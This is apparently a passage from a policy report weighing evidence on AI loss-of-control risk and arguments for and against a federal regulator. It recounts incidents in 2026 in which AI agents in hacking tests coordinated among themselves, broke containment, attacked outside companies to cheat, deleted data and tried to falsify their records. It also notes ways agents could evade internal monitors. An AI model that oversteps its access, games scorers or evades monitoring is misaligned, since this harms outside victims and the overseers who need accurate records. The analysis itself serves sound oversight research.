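The review has weaknesses. All three raters agreed on only 60% of the scores, although outright contradictions were rare. They chose studies partly by how influential the studies were, which favours striking results over null ones. The two lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of these weaknesses would tend to make the risk look better supported, but the verdict was still only "weakly plausible", so a sceptic can fairly cite the review.

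The sceptic should also mention that the review covers models released up to mid-2025. The models that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were much newer. Uuk and colleagues describe the review as a baseline for monitoring that does not set an upper limit on the risk.

#### Evidence that researchers cannot responsibly collect

The abstract also argues, though the paper does not develop the point, that responsible research may be unable to produce realistic evidence of the most dangerous properties. To test whether a model could really copy itself out of a company and avoid recapture, researchers would have to let it try on the real internet. Careful researchers use a simulation instead, and reviewers then mark the study down for being unrealistic.

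If this is right, asking for strong, realistic evidence of the worst behaviour amounts to waiting for an accident. But if supporters can always explain weak evidence by pointing to research ethics, no result would ever count against the risk.

I would therefore limit it to the few behaviours that are too dangerous to try. Researchers can safely test whether models cheat, and the Phuong study shows that they can also get fairly strong negative results.

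### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The July incident was an accident, and no responsible researcher would have set it up deliberately. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran the test on many separate agents at once. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work alone.

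Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. Instead of giving up, many agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- Late May: During earlier training runs, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security problems in July did not realise how significant this was.
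- 4–8 July: The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its security tests. By 8 July agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of information that would help them cheat.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 19 July: A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. Agents had by then also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
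- 20–21 July: OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face, told the company, and made its own role public.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems without help from OpenAI. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. OpenAI noticed the break-in eight days after it began, more than seven weeks after OpenAI's own staff had first seen the behaviour behind it.

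Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task, but they joined anyway, largely because they expected it to help the group cheat. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

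A few agents refused to take part. The rest gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) added that its models had got into four accounts on four other services.

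Uuk and colleagues wrote that the main uncertainty about reward hacking was whether models would do it under natural conditions. The incident partly resolves that uncertainty, because nobody at OpenAI had built a scenario to tempt the agents into attacking another company, yet hundreds of them did. It is much weaker evidence about self-preservation, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

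OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases among 141,006 test runs. The company found a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million records turned up nothing else as serious.

These tests also asked a model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude did not have to break out. What it did next varied:

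- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
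- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic could reach two of the first three victims before it published its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. On 9 September, it withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case and changed the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not change the model's behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue the task, which they called biased reasoning, and they also called its behaviour reckless.

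The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, because the model usually continued the attack.

The September assessment was partly reassuring. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It considered the behaviour a more serious form of problems it had already reported, not a new kind of problem. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its first explanation had held up for only about six weeks. It has since agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

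Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the access was deliberate, a configuration error cannot explain this case.

Meta confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

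Irregular also ran the tests in which Anthropic's first three incidents happened. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are therefore weak evidence that several companies independently failed at containment. They are better evidence about how the models behave, since systems from all three developers attacked real companies once they could reach them.

### How the incidents score

| Incident | Laboratory tendency | Unintended escape | Material harm | Catastrophe |
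|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: later tests measured the same tendency | Yes: the models broke out | Yes, but limited: stolen data and credentials | No |
| Anthropic, four cases | Yes: later tests reproduced similar behaviour | Partly: the connection was open, but the attacks were unintended | Yes, but limited: stolen data and deleted records | No |
| Claude at the UK institute | Unclear | Partly: the model had internet access but exceeded its authority | Unclear | No |
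| Meta | Unclear | Partly: the connection was open | A break-in, with unclear losses | No |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear how the model got out, but it hacked three companies | Three break-ins, with unclear losses | No |

The second standard has been met, most clearly by OpenAI's models. Whether the third has been met depends on the threshold. The summer's incidents meet it if any real loss to an outsider counts, but fall far short if it requires deaths or a billion dollars in damage. All of the incidents appear to be deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues use.

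In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the July 2026 case a clear warning shot and distinguish it from two earlier episodes. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude for espionage, but people directed it. Claude Mythos Preview later escaped from a test environment, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not attack anybody afterward. In the July case, the models chose the target themselves, and their developer did not want them to attack it.

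### Was it the models or the companies?

The legal scholar Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that OpenAI turned its failure into an advertisement. OpenAI's first statement described models so capable and determined that they had fought their way out. On her reading, the company had switched off its safeguards, contained its models badly and exposed a third party to harm. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She worries that Congress will accept the dramatic version and choose dramatic remedies, such as a kill switch, over audits, incident reports and liability.

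Later evidence supports part of this. OpenAI's August report showed that staff had seen warning signs in May and that the company restarted its tests in July without understanding those signs. The open connections at Anthropic and Meta were plain mistakes.

But Klonick wrote in July, before the detailed reports. Her claim that somebody "left the door open" fits OpenAI's case less well than the others, because OpenAI's models got out by finding flaws that nobody had known about. Bad containment and bad behaviour by the model can also both explain an incident. Bad containment matters only if a model gets out, and in these cases the models then broke into other people's systems. Klonick herself accepts that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication.

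Her point matters more for what a regulator should do than for whether the risk is real. If careless companies are the main problem, inspecting their test environments may help more than being able to shut models down.

A related objection is that these models had been told to hack. A model that attacks the wrong computer during a hacking exercise has strayed less from its task than one that starts hacking while doing someone's accounts. For this reason, Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI's training records weaken the objection somewhat. OpenAI described one case in which an agent told to recreate a software package instead exploited an unknown flaw to copy the original. The agent was cheating rather than attacking an outsider, but its task had nothing to do with hacking.

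### Do reduced safeguards explain it?

Both companies had removed some protections to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that the company's production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. A sceptic can reasonably say that we can learn little from the incidents about the products people use.

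These incidents are evidence about models inside the companies, where a loss-of-control regulator would have much of its work. Developers will keep testing models without full safeguards because they need to know how the models behave. The protections are also imperfect. Anthropic checked a new set of monitors against its past incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor also classified the setting as one.

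### Does it matter that the harm was small?

Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face ended the attack within days. Human criminals do more damage to companies every week. An agent trying to raise its test score is also very different from a system that nobody can ever switch off. For people who think policy should follow demonstrated harm, this is a good reason to wait, and it counts strongly against any claim that the incidents prove a catastrophe is coming.

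The usual reply is that the harm was small partly by luck. Hugging Face happened to have good detection, while two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents noticed nothing. The research model that stopped the first time usually continued when Anthropic reran the case. The agents were also trying to get test answers, which limited what they were likely to damage.

That reply is fair, but almost any minor accident could have been worse. The more useful evidence did not depend on luck. Agents ignored limits they had recognised, hundreds of them cooperated without permission, and the developer did not notice for more than a week. Those facts would matter just as much if there had been no damage. They show that a frontier developer can lose control of its models for a while without knowing it, but not that it would be unable to regain it.

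## The argument that policy should target demonstrable harms

Many people accept that AI companies briefly lost control of models in the summer of 2026 and still think that Congress should not build a regulator around loss of control. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.
2. Policy should respond to marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond what existing tools already pose.
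3. Existing law on negligence, computer crime and product safety covers the harms that do occur.
4. A regulator built around an imagined failure will look for the wrong thing.

The conclusion is that government should assign responsibility for a harm once somebody has demonstrated it.

The argument's four premises come from different people, few of whom would accept all four. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a powerful technology of a familiar kind, like electricity, and think people will adopt it gradually and can keep it under control.

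### Can anyone estimate the probability of a catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor address the first premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that every estimate of AI catastrophe is only a personal judgment, because forecasters have neither past cases to count nor a model to extrapolate from. An insurer, by contrast, can justify a probability by counting past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can use a physical model to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen.

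Those judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The 75th-percentile expert put it at 12%, at least 100 times the figure from the 25th-percentile superforecaster.

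Track records are not enough to decide which forecaster to believe about rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster was better.

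They conclude from this that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their 2025 essay, they call catastrophic misalignment, unlike nuclear war, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from a group that expects very rapid AI progress, disputes that contrast. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, and two skilled groups once differed by a factor of 10 on the yearly risk of dying in one. In early March 2020, some observers thought a COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about, because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it. Being very unsure whether something is dangerous is a poor reason to treat it as safe. A reader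 of the newsletter added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that there is little empirical evidence for these probabilities but points out that policymakers have other tools for handling uncertainty.

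Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people. They still favour government policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. This is a good argument against licences, but not against a response plan alone.

The premise is also about catastrophe, and smaller losses of control can now be counted. The results of Anthropic's first search work out to about one incident per 47,000 test runs. That rate depended on tests with an open internet connection, so we can infer little from it about other settings, but an insurer could start from a count like this.

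### How much risk does AI add?

In 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that government should depart from the existing regulatory regime only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also discusses *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which calls for research on the marginal risk of AI for each kind of danger.

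A test of demonstrable harm keeps officials from blaming AI for old problems. Narayanan and Kapoor note that information about biological weapons is already widely available online, so a chatbot's ability to repeat some of it is little evidence of a new danger. Restricting dangerous materials and equipment would work whether or not the attacker had used AI. They make a similar point about hacking in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). For years, freely available automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders adopted them too.

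Marginal risk is easiest to apply to misuse, because an analyst can compare the same criminal with and without a model. That comparison isn't possible for loss of control, which involves no criminal. The closest older example may be a computer worm that spreads further than its author expected, but somebody has to write and release the worm. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target in July, so AI did add something new, an attack that no person had intended. The damage was small by the standards of ordinary cybercrime, so someone who measures marginal risk by losses can still call it low.

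The baseline also matters, because if officials compare each new model with those already available, every model may seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing. Casado's comparison with existing computer systems avoids this problem, as long as "existing" does not come to include recent AI models.

Measuring marginal risk also requires information that companies hold. Casper and colleagues therefore treat missing evidence as a reason to pass rules that would produce it.

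### Does existing law cover the harm?

Adam Thierer and other defenders of "permissionless innovation" think that people should generally be free to try a new technology without asking permission first, and that courts and existing regulators can deal with the harms that follow. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a milder version of this view. They argue that most high-risk industries already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI, and that people who call AI a "wild west" are focusing too narrowly on rules for models.

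Existing law offers some recourse after an incident like July's. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, arguing that a careful company would have contained its tests better. Computer-crime law covers a person who uses a model to break into a server, and product-safety law covers many injuries from goods a company sells.

Existing law has gaps when a model escapes from a test. Nobody has bought an unreleased research model, so product laws may not apply. Prosecutors generally need to show that a person meant to break in. Victims can't sue for negligence unless they know about the intrusion, and some of this summer's victims did not.

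The legal scholar Kolt (2024) raises a more general objection, that AI developers are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause and face strong pressure to outpace their competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They list uncertainty about causation among the limits of liability and contrast transport, where tracing an accident to a faulty product is fairly easy, with social media, where researchers still dispute who caused what. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

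A defender of existing law could reply that Congress should repair liability instead of creating a regulator, for example by making developers tell victims about break-ins. That would help the victims sue, but nobody would learn whether the same fault had appeared at three companies unless the companies reported to a common recipient.

Narayanan and Kapoor also do not oppose every new law. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, their argument does not extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Since this summer, break-ins by models during testing arguably count among those harms.

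### Would the regulator look for the wrong thing?

Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern and derails law. Butterick (2026) describes a similar mistake in *Big AI to humanity*, calling it the "Skynet fallacy" after the malevolent AI in the *Terminator* films. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright suits over AI training, thinks such stories mainly express fear and do not lead to realistic policy.

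Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials who concentrate on models may neglect the places where harm would happen, such as power grids. They also doubt that a system that took instructions dangerously literally would stay in use for long. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, they write, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign".

The OpenAI case is mixed evidence for that prediction. OpenAI kept testing after its staff saw the first warning signs, but the failure came during testing, before anybody had trusted the models with important work. The agents also gained nothing by cheating, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that agents trained to pursue a single score will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

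Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend, and treats it as evidence supporting people who had imagined such failures. Butterick also accepts that models hacking out of their containers is plausible and already happening. He objects to the next step in the story, where the escaped model designs a supervirus.

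A sceptic can answer that predicting a failure in general terms is different from knowing where to look for it. An inspector expecting a model that schemes to survive could have missed hundreds of agents sharing tips about a test. But a list of proven harms can also misdirect officials. CAISI's 2025 instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks" did not list loss of control as an example, and a year later models from several companies broke into other people's systems.

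Both problems get smaller if a mandate specifies events and not their causes. An official responsible for any model that gets into systems its developer doesn't own would not first have to decide whether the model was scheming, cheating or confused.

### Resilience and the turn to defence

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, defenders responded by paying people to report software flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at patching, rather than by restricting access to computers. For biological threats, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Such defences work against a misaligned model as well as a human attacker.

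Their May 2026 essay gives three signs that a government intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification:

- It restricts activity because of anticipated harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They were writing mainly about misuse, where a rule for developers puts the burden of criminals' actions on companies. When a model escapes from a test, the developer is the one running the test, so the second sign mostly doesn't apply. An act of Congress would avoid the third sign. A law requiring developers to contain their own models would then be extraordinary mainly because the worst harms are still anticipated, and this summer's incidents weaken even that objection.

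The security expert Bruce Schneier made a stronger case for defence after the OpenAI breach. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published on Schneier on Security, he agrees that models will keep doing what people ask in ways they don't want, because people can never specify a goal completely. But he considers export controls, kill switches, research pauses and other attempts at control futile. Most of these apply in only one country, and most do not affect models that people run on their own machines. He puts any American lead at a few months and says many models could have carried out the July attack, including Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivals the American ones and is free to download.

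Controls can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the attack because both companies had limited their models' cybersecurity abilities, so it used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the Trump administration had required those limits as a condition of release. Frustration with the limits led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, though Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort for open models. Schneier wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced cyber abilities.

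This is good evidence that a poorly targeted restriction can do harm, but it is less convincing as a case against all oversight. Most of the controls on Schneier's list limit who can use a model or what users can do with it, whereas the July attack began inside an American company that American officials could inspect. Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented that attack, though it would not affect a Chinese model running on someone's laptop.

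Defence was also uneven this summer, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk. The AI Futures Project adds that defence may fail completely against much more capable systems. The defenders' AI may not protect anyone if it is misaligned too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want the federal government to organise resilience by funding defences, coordinating agencies, building early warning systems and spreading information quickly. They admit that the government is not known for doing this well and that its record so far is underwhelming.

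### Have the incidents changed anyone's mind?

Narayanan does not seem to have changed his position since Hugging Face disclosed its breach. In a keynote posted on 13 July, three days before the disclosure, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He was still arguing for the framework on 9 October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). His position is consistent with the breach, since models that break into a company to cheat on a test are not the discontinuity he described.

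In 2024, Butterick predicted that a catastrophe from failed alignment was much more likely than one from a malignant AI, and in September he wrote that the prediction was in some sense "ripening". The statements by Casado and by Bommasani and colleagues date from 2024, so they cannot show how these writers view a real escape.

In September 2024, before the incidents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut a model down. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. In his veto message, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, Newsom called for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". He also said that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe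 before acting. The next year he signed SB 53, the state's disclosure and incident-reporting law.

### Does the argument rule out a named official?

Newsom's two decisions suggest that a demand for evidence can block binding safety duties while still allowing disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar distinction, reserving their "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". A response plan is not highly committal because it is easy to cancel. They also support incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues point out that their paper gives regulators no particular role in either.

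In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, which they expect to help however AI develops. A year later they listed transparency and auditing among the measures that both camps support, and complained that the federal government had not acted. They even considered voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention. The AI Futures Project, which disagrees with them about much else, calls them "maybe 75% allies" and supports many of the same measures.

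Industry resistance to the June House draft, which would have written CAISI into law, also focused on its more demanding provisions. The trade group NetChoice objected that the draft's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen worried instead that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

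Two objections apply even to the most limited step. First, staff who prepare for loss of control are not available for other work, such as helping hospitals secure their networks. This is a reason to keep the office small or give it new money. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally in competition, to one in charge of everything, though they concede that having several could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A named official could coordinate several agencies without replacing them, and somebody has to decide which agency calls the developer first.

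The argument is strongest against licensing, which would delay every model, including harmless ones, because of harm that might never happen. Emergency orders are a harder case. An order to halt a model would apply to the company running it and could be based on a statute, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could issue one because of foreseen harm. Someone who accepts the four premises could reasonably ask Congress to require that such an order cite something the model has already done.

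## Whether the evidence can be gathered without a regulator

An emergency order can cite what a model has done only if officials know about it, and developers hold most of the evidence, including test logs, training records and unreleased models. No federal body has a duty to collect that evidence or the power to demand it. If government must wait for strong evidence before creating such a body, it could wait indefinitely, however great the danger. Supporters of early designation call this requirement circular, because gathering the evidence would require a regulator.

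The claim that the evidence can't be gathered without a regulator is a factual one, and it could be false. Companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings, victims notice break-ins, and developers invite in outside researchers, all of which happened in 2026.

### The case for evidence-seeking rules

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al.) argues that the evidence about AI is biased as well as thin. The bias most relevant to loss of control is selective disclosure. For example, Bing Chat, a web assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023, occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had caused it, so other developers could not learn from them.

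There is also more evidence about dangers that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches, which had made it easier for engineers to discount safety warnings. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, but the most dangerous behaviours are often the hardest to test responsibly. And many AI researchers work for, or have taken money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

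Casper and colleagues expect these biases to make AI look safer than it is, but they can also make it look more dangerous. If Klonick is right about OpenAI, a company can gain from making its model sound dangerous. Bias in either direction is a reason for officials to want their own access.

The paper's remedy depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing information. If a registration rule covers too many companies, the main harm is some unnecessary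 paperwork.

The distinction is not always clear. A rule requiring people to supervise all AI research inside a company concerns how the company works, but it could also forbid fully automated research. The argument is stronger if it covers only evidence-seeking policy, meaning rules that make developers produce or disclose information about risk without limiting what they may build.

Most of the paper's 15 proposed goals fit that narrower description:

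- A public institute studies AI risks and evaluates systems.
- Developers register their frontier models and document nine things in all, counting the registration: basic facts about each model, their own risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
- The public can read redacted versions of these documents and the authorities can read them in full. Courts can compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers.
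- Developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the United States had met only the first of the 15 goals. They thought proposals for registration and for reporting computing resources would have partly met two more, and that the country had made no progress on the other 12. State laws on safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and audits have since filled some of the gaps.

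The goals are deliberately "risk-agnostic", meaning they would apply whichever danger turned out to matter. That should make them easier to accept for people who doubt that loss of control is a serious danger, but it also means they do not establish a need for a regulator devoted to loss of control. They require an office that can receive and understand the documents, which an existing agency could provide.

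Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is cost. They reply that documentation is much cheaper than restrictions and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised some of the most burdensome measures. The second is that collecting information leads to stricter rules later. They reply that it would do so only by persuading policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information.

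That second reply depends on policymakers interpreting the information correctly. Reported incidents will probably jump in the first year of any reporting law simply because companies have started reporting, and an advocate could present the jump as a surge in danger. Neither reply deals with trade secrets, which limited what the public could learn in 2026.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

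Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which tried to delay regulation by promoting doubt about the science and asking for more research. They print three similar-sounding quotations with the subject hidden and invite readers to guess who said what. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the last from the 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed California's SB 1047.

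They add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the affiliations.

Similar wording is weak evidence, though. People also ask for more proof when a feared danger turns out to be small, but books rarely quote them. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing deaths that researchers had counted, while nobody has counted any deaths from AI loss of control. Tobacco companies also denied the danger, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the AI industry to slow down.

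The comparison understates the problem in one respect. Epidemiologists could count cancers among smokers without a cigarette company's permission. Predictions of damage to the ozone layer led scientists to look for it, and they could take their own measurements. Somebody who predicts that an unreleased model will misbehave cannot check unless the developer provides access.

### The California report

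People who ask for evidence can also support rules that produce it. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report on AI policy in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. Rishi Bommasani, first author on *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, was one of the report's two lead writers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harms already observed. Because the current evidence is limited, it recommends policies that generate more, an approach it calls "trust but verify". These policies include disclosure requirements, whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release.

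They took no position on any particular bill and suggested that existing authorities might be able to handle the problems a reporting system uncovered, without new powers specific to AI. That weakens the case for a new agency, but somebody would still have to receive the reports.

### How the 2026 incidents became known

No law clearly required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack injured nobody, so it probably fell below California's reporting threshold, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The public found out because Hugging Face published what it knew and OpenAI then came forward.

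After that, voluntary disclosure worked fairly well. OpenAI published its own account in late August and let outsiders investigate. Their investigation corrected an early belief that only one or two agents had taken part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It also found that agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. Even so, a new federal office might not have produced as much in six weeks.

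The discovery depended more on luck. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents for the search, and they overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found the incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator. METR's involvement therefore produced new evidence before METR had finished, or perhaps even started, reading the files.

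If Hugging Face's security had been weaker, the cases at other companies might have stayed hidden much longer. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July suggests that the company would have noticed something eventually, but nobody can know what it would have told the public.

### What METR could and could not see

METR has published several studies of the two companies since August. Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the software that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic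 in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes that project as 11 weeks of work by a small team.

| Subject | Access | Control over publication | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact, but removed nothing important beyond what the report notes | OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 7–13 July |
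| OpenAI's monitoring | Two testers had three weeks, internal code and about a dozen interviews | A 61-page report went to OpenAI staff, and METR published a separate account | The testers did not evaluate changes that were under way |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument | The reviewers read Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but did neither | The reviewers had no other internal evidence |
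| Pace of Anthropic's research | The team saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | The team had no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models |

OpenAI had planned for the first of these investigations to last two days, but it invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. However, the period they investigated excluded the warning signs of late May, and most of what the public knows about those signs comes from OpenAI.

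Researchers with access to AI companies learned things that the public could not have. Rein and Kaufman found several ways in which agents could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated that claim. An inspector with a legal right to return could check it. At Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that the company had left out of its public report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

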